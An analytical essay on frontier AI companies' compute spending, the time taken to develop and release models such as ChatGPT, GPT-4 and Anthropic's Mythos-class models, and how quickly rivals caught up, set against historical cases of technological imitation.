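| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

The row for the fourth quarter of 2025 is a reconstruction. Its revenue is the $4.5 billion that Anthropic projected for the year, minus revenue in the first nine months. Its compute expense is that revenue divided by about 0.7, the ratio of revenue to compute expense that *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) took from the filing.

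Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to what it spends on development. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financial instruments, which used no cash. Its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was only $693 million. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs. That can't be right, because revenue was well above the entire computing bill and the operating loss was $567 million.

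Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, of which computing was 53%. Its customers were by then paying for nearly all of its research as well as their own use of the models. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

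### Separating research from inference

Sacra points out that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense includes other uses besides serving customers, so the total alone does not show how much went to R&D compute.

The filing and the earlier press report together give a rough estimate of training's share of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in 2025. That expense was $4.4 billion in the first nine months and, by the reconstruction above, about $2.8 billion in the fourth quarter, for a total of about $7.2 billion. The reported $4.1 billion for training would be 57% of that total. The two sources may define their categories differently, so the true share could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

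Training's share of the computing bill has probably fallen since. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as large as a year earlier, while the computing bill was just under four times as large. Higher prices and more efficient inference could explain part of the difference, but customers were almost certainly using much more computing. If training's share stayed at 57%, training cost about $10.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

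SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reporting profitability with and without training costs. A company that is profitable without training costs earns more from its existing models than it spends on running them, but it may still be losing money once the cost of developing the next ones is included.

### OpenAI's accounts

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes OpenAI's audited financial statement for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so its operating loss was $20.9 billion. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

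That suggests a computing bill of well over $10 billion, but it does not show how much went to R&D. Payments to Microsoft cover inference as well as research, and they exclude what OpenAI paid other suppliers. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. If half of that goes to R&D, and final training runs take 9.6% of the R&D share as they did in 2024, the year's final runs would cost about $2.4 billion in total. On those assumptions, a single run costing more than $1 billion would be affordable but would use a large part of the budget for final runs. OpenAI may have changed how it divides its spending since 2024.

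### Growth in compute spending

Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would spend nearly $40 billion in a full year, about 90 times as much.

The accounts support the fourfold rate. The 2025 total of about $7.2 billion is 17 times the 2023 figure, or 4.1 times growth a year. Growth has been a little faster recently, and the total for the third quarter of 2026 was 4.8 times that of the same quarter in 2025. Some of this increase came from higher prices. Anthropic earned less revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter than in the second. According to Sacra, Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which cost more than its usual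 supply.

These rates are for all computing, so they don't show how fast the cost of developing models is rising. A company's total can grow quickly just because more people use its products. At OpenAI, R&D's share of the total fell between 2024 and 2025, so R&D spending grew more slowly than the total.

Spending and computing power grow at different rates too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, or about four times as many each year. If spending tripled each year while computing power quadrupled, each dollar bought about a third more computing every year. This is less than the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar mentioned earlier, but the two estimates cover different periods and OpenAI doesn't buy all its computing at the price of new chips.

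Followers have much less revenue to pay for such growth. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of the six belong to larger companies that can fund them from other businesses, so these can spend more than they earn from AI.

Anthropic cannot keep quadrupling its spending every year for long, since two more years at that pace would bring it to about $630 billion a year. According to Rubio-Licht's description of the amended filing, Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, but only about $448 billion of that before the end of 2030. Spread evenly over the remaining four years or so, that $448 billion is a little over $100 billion a year, between two and three times the current rate. Anthropic may sign more contracts, but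 to sustain fourfold growth it would need many times more of them than it has now.

Anthropic will also find it hard to cut spending if its revenue is lower than expected. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the October filing, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Since the same chips can often do either research or inference, the contracts don't show how much the company intends to spend on developing models.

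### The cost of a single model

A stock-market filing is more reliable than a press report or an outside estimate. US rules require an independent audit of the annual accounts in an S-1, and a company can be sued for false statements in the filing. Quarterly and half-year figures don't need a full audit, so the 2026 figures are somewhat less reliable than those for complete years.

A company records rent for chips as a computing expense immediately, but records the price of chips it buys gradually, as depreciation. Anthropic has mostly rented chips so far, and its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. Tully reports that Anthropic is starting to buy chips for some data centres, so its cash spending could rise well before its reported computing expense does.

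More detailed reporting would help separate spending on research from spending on inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that the public should be able to follow, including how a company allocates its computing. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company.

Models share research, so even a perfect division of spending would not give the cost of one model. Suppose a company spends $900 million on experiments and uses the results in three models, each with a final run of $100 million. Each model cost $100 million if only its final run counts, and $400 million if a third of the experiments count too. But if the company had built only one model and still needed all the experiments, it would have spent $1 billion.

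## How long ChatGPT, GPT-4 and later models took to develop

Models share development time and money, so how long one model took is as hard to isolate as what it cost. OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the best-documented cases because the company has published some dates and its staff have described the work to reporters.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT goes back to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. GPT-3 was a base model, and its output often didn't match what the user wanted. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, which it had post-trained to follow instructions.

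OpenAI made ChatGPT in nearly the same way as InstructGPT, starting from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3. That model finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022). The main change was the addition of dialogues in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogues.

ChatGPT's chat window came from WebGPT, a December 2021 system that could search the web and write answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team connected a similar interface to GPT-3.5 and gave the prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, only about a tenth of whom used it every day.

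OpenAI then shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on narrower products, but returned to it in November after the alternatives failed to win over its own staff, according to a Forbes report that Willison (2025) quotes. Another motive was some executives' fear that a rival would release a chatbot first, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, which Tony (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*

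OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Roose says this was 13 days after staff heard about the plan. Rachitsky, in *Inside ChatGPT*, reports ten days from the decision to the launch, and The Verge reports two weeks. The team had already built much of the system, so it spent the time mostly on "red teaming", or attacking the system to find its weaknesses.

Whether the final effort took ten days or fourteen makes little difference. The choice of starting point makes a very large one:

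| Starting point | Time until ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (mid-2020) | about 2½ years |
| WebGPT (December 2021) | about 1 year |
| InstructGPT (January 2022) | about 10 months |
| End of GPT-3.5's training (early 2022) | 8–11 months |
| Decision to release (mid-November 2022) | 10–14 days |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The two-week figure is how long OpenAI needed to launch a product once it had a trained model and a working prototype. A rival without a comparable model had to do most of the work in the rows above before it could hope to match that time.

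ChatGPT's abilities were also older than the product. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on it. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and the models before it. His colleague Jan Leike said software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. November 2022 is the right date for studying when the public got a useful chatbot, but using it as the date when models reached that level of benchmark performance is most of a year late and makes every follower look closer than it was.

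### GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and was released on 14 March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues put the time between the two at 218 days, which would mean training ended on 8 August.

"Finished training" here means roughly the end of pretraining, since much post-training followed. OpenAI spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour, using lessons from adversarial tests and from ChatGPT. In August it began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. They tried to make early versions do harm, OpenAI changed the model in response, and the experts tried again. For example, when they showed that GPT-4 could help someone make dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected more data to teach it to refuse.

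OpenAI also added a reward for safe behaviour to the reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The company wrote usage policies and monitored for abuse with classifiers, which are programs that detect particular kinds of content. It was still running test attacks on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 complied with disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did.

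This work did little for GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI reported that the model's abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered exam performance unless the developers took care to prevent it. So the company probably had a model that could achieve most of these exam scores about seven months before it published them.

Safety work may not explain the whole wait. Roose's sources said that GPT-4 was nearly ready in mid-November, after months of testing, and that OpenAI already planned to release it in early 2023. The company used some of the remaining four months to learn from ChatGPT's users. It might have taken less time if a competitor had been closer, but the public record doesn't show how much less.

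The whole project took much longer than 218 days. Over the two years before release, OpenAI rebuilt its training software and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure. GPT-3.5 was the first "test run" of the new system, and OpenAI used it to find and fix bugs. Researchers also trained small models, some with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, to predict how well the full run would go. The rebuilding was part of developing both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so adding their development times together counts it twice.

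GPT-4's training run can have lasted seven months at most. It started after the GPT-3.5 run, which ended in early 2022, and was over by about 8 August. The maximum is shorter if OpenAI needed some weeks to fix the bugs before starting.

### How long training runs last

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years. It fitted this trend to the estimated run lengths of 38 models released since then, each of which was among the five largest by computation when it came out.

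Epoch AI argues that this can't go on for much longer, because a very long run starts with chips and methods that are out of date by the time it ends. Suppose a company wants a model by a certain date and has a fixed sum for chips. A run lasting *L* years has to begin *L* years before that date. A larger *L* gives the chips more time to compute, but the company has to buy them earlier, when each dollar buys less, and has to use older algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor *g* each year, then

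useful computation ∝ *L* × *g*^(−*L*)

and the best length is

*L* = 1 ÷ ln *g*

Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Multiplying the two makes *g* about 4.05, and the formula then gives 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. This is Epoch AI's median estimate, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

By the same formula, a run of six or twelve months achieves only about 6% less than one of 8.6 months, while a three-month run achieves a third less and an eighteen-month run 30% less. The formula ignores what else a company could do with the chips once it has bought them. A company that could use them for experiments or for customers has a reason to stop well before 8.6 months.

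Faster research would further lower the limit on how long a training run should last. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to sixfold a year. The best length for a run is about twelve months at twofold and under six months at sixfold. So if AI tools speed up the discovery of better training methods, developers should want shorter runs.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that the trend toward longer training runs will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in computation.

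DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took much less time to train. DeepSeek's figures of 2,664,000 chip-hours and 2,048 chips imply 1,301 hours of pretraining, or 54 days, if all the chips ran throughout. The run was short mainly because the model needed only about a sixth as much computation as GPT-4. If training speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, the same run would have taken less than a week with ten times as many.

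The length of a training run therefore reflects the size of the model and the number of chips more than how hard the model was to develop. It is only a minimum for the time a rival would need. DeepSeek-V3's 54 days, for example, don't include the earlier work on DeepSeek-V2.

### Time between releases

New models now come out much more often than in 2023. Cloutier and colleagues divide the recent history of language models into three periods and give the average time between leading releases in each:

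| Period | Average time between releases |
|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | 213 days |
| Reasoning models, 2024–2025 | 120 days |
| Agents, from 2025 | 51 days |

Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

The averages may not cover the same companies. The 51-day average appears to combine OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases, but during the reasoning period, according to the same article, OpenAI and Google led and Anthropic never competed for the lead. Two companies that each release a model every 102 days together average one every 51 days. If the 120-day average covered only one company, each developer's pace would have changed only from 120 days to about 102.

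Even a real rise in the number of releases doesn't prove that developers build models faster. Companies work on several at once, as OpenAI did when it prepared ChatGPT while testing GPT-4. For a company that works at a steady pace,

models in production = development time ÷ time between releases

If each model takes 600 days to develop, a company that releases one every 200 days has three in development at once, and a company that releases one every 50 days has twelve. The second company releases new models four times as often, but each still takes 600 days to develop. Growing budgets make this additional parallel work possible. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, has been rising fourfold a year.

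Many releases are also updates to existing models. If Epoch AI's trend has held, a frontier training run now lasts about seven months, so a company that releases a model every few months must be overlapping its runs or reusing models it has already trained. ChatGPT was a new version of a model that developers could already use. OpenAI made GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, as Cloutier and colleagues note, so two of the releases in the early period did little to advance frontier capabilities.

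In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as an upgraded version of the June model. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it repeated the pretraining, but an upgrade can reuse nearly all of the earlier model's pretraining. On the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic also gave selected partners the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.

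A better measure of speed would be how much the leading companies' models improve each month. A company that releases one large improvement a year may be progressing faster than one that releases six small ones.

### Models held back before release

Anthropic's Mythos models show that a model can be finished long before its public release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that the model showed early signs of very strong abilities during training. The company worried that the model might damage internal systems, so it reviewed it for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026.

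Tests then showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It set up a programme called Project Glasswing to give access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's safety policy had not required this restriction.

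Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on 9 June. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) quotes the company's head of product management for research, who said the timing was due to Anthropic now having strong enough safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when new classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, or attempts at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Participants in an external competition spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get around the safeguards without finding a universal method.

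Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that the government first let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). By 1 July Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

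| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Days since staff access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | 0 |
| 7 April | Selected partners as well | 42 |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) | 105 |
| 12 June | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | 108 |
| 26 June | Some US organisations (Mythos 5) | 122 |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) | 127 |

OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The framework need not delay a release if developers hand over the model while they are still testing it themselves, but it could add up to a month if they finish their own tests first.

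Anthropic continued development during part of the 105 days between staff access and the public release. Mythos Preview was still changing after 24 February, and Fable 5 is a different model. Anthropic told partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, and puts the two at almost the same level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 160 and about 161. If that is right, Anthropic spent part of the spring reducing the cost of offering capabilities it already had.

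### What the delays do to a measured lag

If we treat Fable 5 as equal to Mythos Preview, and a rival releases a model equal to both on 1 January 2027, the rival's lag depends on which of Anthropic's dates we count from.

| Clock starts at | Lag |
|---|---|
| Staff access, 24 February | 10.2 months |
| Partner access, 7 April | 8.8 months |
| First public release, 9 June | 6.8 months |
| Restored public access, 1 July | 6.0 months |

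The longest of these is 70% longer than the shortest, even though the two companies and the models are the same. If the rival had also held its model back for a month, the lag from when Anthropic's staff got access to when the rival finished its model would be 9.2 months.

The right starting date depends on the purpose. An investor measuring how long Anthropic could sell an ability that nobody else offered should start from the public release, and might leave out the 18 days when the government kept the model off the market. Someone measuring how far ahead Anthropic's research is should start from the staff's first access, or earlier. The export controls did not affect what Anthropic could build. scaling01's projections of how long Chinese developers will take to match Mythos Preview count from 7 April, so counting from 24 February would add six weeks to each.

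The effect of delaying a release also depends on how the rival learns. A rival that works independently keeps making progress during the delay, so each month the leader waits shortens the lag between releases by a month. A rival that relies on distillation can't start until it can use the leader's model, so each month of delay holds the rival back by about a month too. In that case, the lag between releases stays the same while the lag between completions grows.

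An unreleased model distorts some measures of the gap but not others. For example, a leader might release a 50-point model on 1 January, finish a 60-point model on 1 April and keep it private until 1 July, while a follower releases its own 50-point model on 1 June. The follower's backward-looking lag is five months whether or not anyone knows about the private model, because that lag depends on when the leader reached 50. But the follower appears to have caught up completely, because it has equalled the best model on the market, when it is actually ten points behind. The private model also affects the forward-looking lag.

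Something like this may have happened in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and just over two weeks after Fable 5 returned. K3 looked level with the US models on many benchmarks. scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had presumably already trained GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 but were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. This is an outsider's guess, and neither company has published the dates that would confirm it. If Fable 5.1 was complete by then, Anthropic held it back for at least six weeks.

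Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models catch up about twice as fast in each successive period, and they doubt that more safety testing by the leaders explains the trend. They argue that long waits before release are not new. GPT-4 came out 218 days after its training ended, whereas the public got Fable 5 about 114 days after Mythos Preview's training ended, if that was in mid-February. On those figures, the leaders' waits have become shorter, so correcting for them would not make the trend disappear.

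The comparison rests on two models, though, and Cloutier and colleagues measure the lags from different ones. They start from GPT-3.5 Turbo in the early period and from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in the latest one. Correcting those lags would require knowing how long after completion each of these models was released, and the same for the open-weight models that matched them. scaling01 thinks US companies' more thorough safety testing might add about a month to the gap with China, but does not derive the figure from completion dates.

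## Case histories of imitation, in earlier industries and in AI

The time between two releases doesn't show how fast a follower works, because the follower may have started before the leader's release or long after it. Economists studying other industries faced this problem decades before language models existed, and their studies provide a baseline for judging whether AI companies imitate each other unusually fast.

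### Earlier industries

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long after the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations in the United States later competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced from 1967 to 1986. If the decline was steady, the interval halved about every 23 years.

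A competitor enters a market when it starts selling its own version, even a worse one, so these intervals are not directly comparable with the time an AI developer needs to match a leader's scores.

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of imitation costs. They chose 48 new products more or less at random from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. On average, imitating a product cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long, according to Mansfield in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The data for 34 products came from actual imitations. The other 14 had no imitators yet, so the innovating firms supplied estimates.

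Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not disclose. Patents themselves were a weak barrier. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the median patent raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, though the figure for prescription drugs was about 30%.

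Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, defines imitation cost broadly, from applied research to factory equipment and the start of marketing. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's research to the launch of its product, so it excludes any time the imitator spent unaware of the innovation or unwilling to copy it.

How soon an imitator can start depends on how fast information leaks. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year.

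Put together, these results can explain why competing products often appear close together. Let *T* be the length of the innovator's project, *s* the time from the start of that project to the start of the imitator's, and *r* the imitator's working time as a fraction of the innovator's. Then

lag between launches = *s* − (1 − *r*) × *T*

Suppose the innovator needs 36 months and the imitator needs 70% as long. If the imitator hears of the project after 12 to 18 months and starts at once, it will launch one to seven months after the innovator. If it waits for the innovator's launch before starting, it will be 25 months behind.

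Ideas take longer to appear in a rival's own publications. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to scientific papers and finds that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. This is consistent with Mansfield's shorter times, because a firm can know about a discovery for years before it finishes any work that cites it.

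### Cold War races

The United States and the Soviet Union competed over technologies that both governments considered vital, and the second country was sometimes only weeks behind.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
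| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The median gap is 20 months, but some entries depend on what counts as a match. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Counting that test as a match would cut the second gap from 36 months to nine. Alan Shepard, the first American in space, did not orbit the Earth as Yuri Gagarin had. John Glenn did in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

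The fission bomb shows that knowing the method may not help much. After Hiroshima every government knew the bomb was possible, and Soviet spies had obtained details of the American design. The Soviet Union still needed four years, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Britain took until October 1952, even though its scientists had worked on the American project. In human spaceflight, by contrast, the United States, like the Soviet Union, already had rockets and astronauts in training when Gagarin flew.

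An AI developer that wants to match a rival likewise has to know that the result is possible, know how to achieve it, and have enough computing power. Followers have differed in which of these they lacked.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, examines GPT-3 and eight similar models. The study counts a model as a replication if its developer trains the same architecture from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's scores on the same benchmarks.

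By that standard, the first successful replication was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. *OPT* (2022) describes the model as comparable to GPT-3 and says its developers wanted to share it with researchers, who could not study the inner workings of models available only through a paid service. But DeepMind, then Google's sister company, had already produced a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication.

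The seven-month figure is the time between OpenAI publishing GPT-3 and DeepMind finishing Gopher. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, about 18 months after GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did, which would make the lag to Gopher's completion about 11 months.

DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. But according to Rethink Priorities, the leading developers had not realized how useful a much larger language model would be, or how predictable the gains from scaling up were. DeepMind was beginning to notice this when GPT-3 came out. Google's own AI researchers had paid less attention and took an estimated 18 months to produce PaLM, which was better than GPT-3. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had kept its results secret, another developer would have discovered them independently after about six months,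 with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months.

For everyone else the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. Most of the method was public, and collecting the data was cheap by comparison. Costs fell a great deal during the two years:

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
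| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's total computing bill was about 12% of OpenAI's, far below the 65% that Mansfield found for ordinary products. Much of the saving came from waiting, which let Meta use Nvidia's A100 chips and software for large-scale training that others had published since 2020. The A100s can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI had used. Mansfield's ratio also covers factories and marketing, which would have raised both companies' totals.

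A larger budget could partly make up for inexperience. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2022 only the top three to seven AI developers had the skills and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with $2 million of computing. With $10 million, a developer could afford mistakes and would need only about four people with a combined two years' experience training models of at least a billion parameters.

The OPT project took an estimated 78 days, compared with 92 for GPT-3, so copying took up only about a ninth of the 23 months. Meta could have finished a year or more earlier if it had decided to start sooner and accepted a higher price. By the time OPT-175B matched GPT-3, OpenAI had already improved on GPT-3 with InstructGPT and GPT-3.5.

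### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. On 30 November 2020, the organisers of CASP14, a contest for such programs, announced that it had won by a wide margin. DeepMind described the design only in outline at the time, and published the architecture, training procedure and code in July 2021.

By then a team led by David Baker at the University of Washington had built its own version, RoseTTAFold. The team posted a paper in June 2021, six and a half months after the contest, and the final version appeared the same day as DeepMind's. Epoch AI treats this as evidence that a small academic group can come close to a leading company's breakthrough with little public information.

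RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. Epoch AI read the programs' average scores on the contest's proteins off a published chart, getting 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The score measures how well a predicted shape fits the real one, with 100% being a perfect fit, so RoseTTAFold's shortfall was about twice as large. OpenFold, another group's retrained version of AlphaFold 2, reached the original's accuracy in 2022, after DeepMind had released the code.

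Computing power was hardly an obstacle. Baker's team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 V100 chips, about 43,000 chip-hours, which would cost $86,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. That estimate appears to use the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed. The chip also has special circuits for AI that are about four times as fast, and if the team used those at the same utilization, RoseTTAFold took nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

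Baker's group was also unusually well prepared. It had worked on protein structure for more than twenty years and had come second to DeepMind in the same contest. It learned from the announcement that much higher accuracy was possible and roughly which kind of network achieved it. A group of equal size without its experience would probably have taken much longer.

### DALL-E 2

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. At first, only a limited number of people could use it. On 22 August, 138 days later, the start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on a good home computer.

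Stable Diffusion was not really a copy of DALL-E 2, because researchers in Munich had published its method, latent diffusion, in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2 appeared. Both systems start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. Latent diffusion does most of this on a compressed version of the picture, which needs much less computation. Meanwhile, the non-profit LAION had published links to more than five billion captioned images that anyone could train on.

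The researchers therefore had a method and data before they saw OpenAI's results, but they lacked enough computing power until Stability AI supplied it. Training took about 150,000 A100 hours, which the company's founder priced at $600,000. A university group could not easily have paid this, but it was a small sum for an investor, and DALL-E 2's popularity made such an investment look attractive.

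Google was quicker still. On 23 May 2022, 47 days after OpenAI's announcement, it described a system called Imagen that beat DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of image quality, 7.3 to 10.4, where lower is better. No company designs and trains such a system from scratch in 47 days, so Google must have started before it saw DALL-E 2. Google did not release Imagen to the public, so people who wanted a free alternative had to wait for Stable Diffusion. How well Stable Diffusion matched DALL-E 2 is partly a matter of taste, because most users compared the two by looking at pictures.

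### GPT-4

GPT-4's lead lasted longer. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023 but withheld its size, hardware, training data and the details of its training. Rivals knew what it could do and knew the general method from GPT-3 and its successors. They had to work out the rest themselves, and they needed far more computing power than GPT-3 had used.

Google had the computing power, and in May 2023 it announced that it was already training its next model, Gemini. On 6 December it presented the largest version, Gemini Ultra. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. But Gemini Ultra got that score by working through each question 32 times. Under the procedure OpenAI had used for GPT-4, it scored 83.7%.

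Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. It scored 86.8% under the same procedure as GPT-4, and later that month it passed the newest version of GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Anthropic had spent part of the intervening year raising money, and Amazon and Google had promised it several billion dollars. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was the first open-weight model to reach a similar level.

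| Event | Days after GPT-4's release |
|---|---|
| Google presents Gemini Ultra | 267 |
| Google opens Gemini Ultra to customers | 331 |
| Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus | 356 |
| Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B | 497 |

These lags start from GPT-4's release. Claude 3 Opus arrived almost 19 months after GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022, though Anthropic spent some of that time on its own testing.

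### o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that its results improved with more training and more time to think. OpenAI hid the model's intermediate steps from users and did not publish the training procedure.

DeepSeek previewed its reasoning work on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

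On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1-preview 44.6%. R1 also beat the 74.4% that OpenAI had published for the full version of o1 while still developing it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, slightly below o1-preview's 73.3%. So 130 days is a fair figure for mathematics, but DeepSeek had not quite caught up in science. Another way of counting puts the lag for o1 at 8.5 months.

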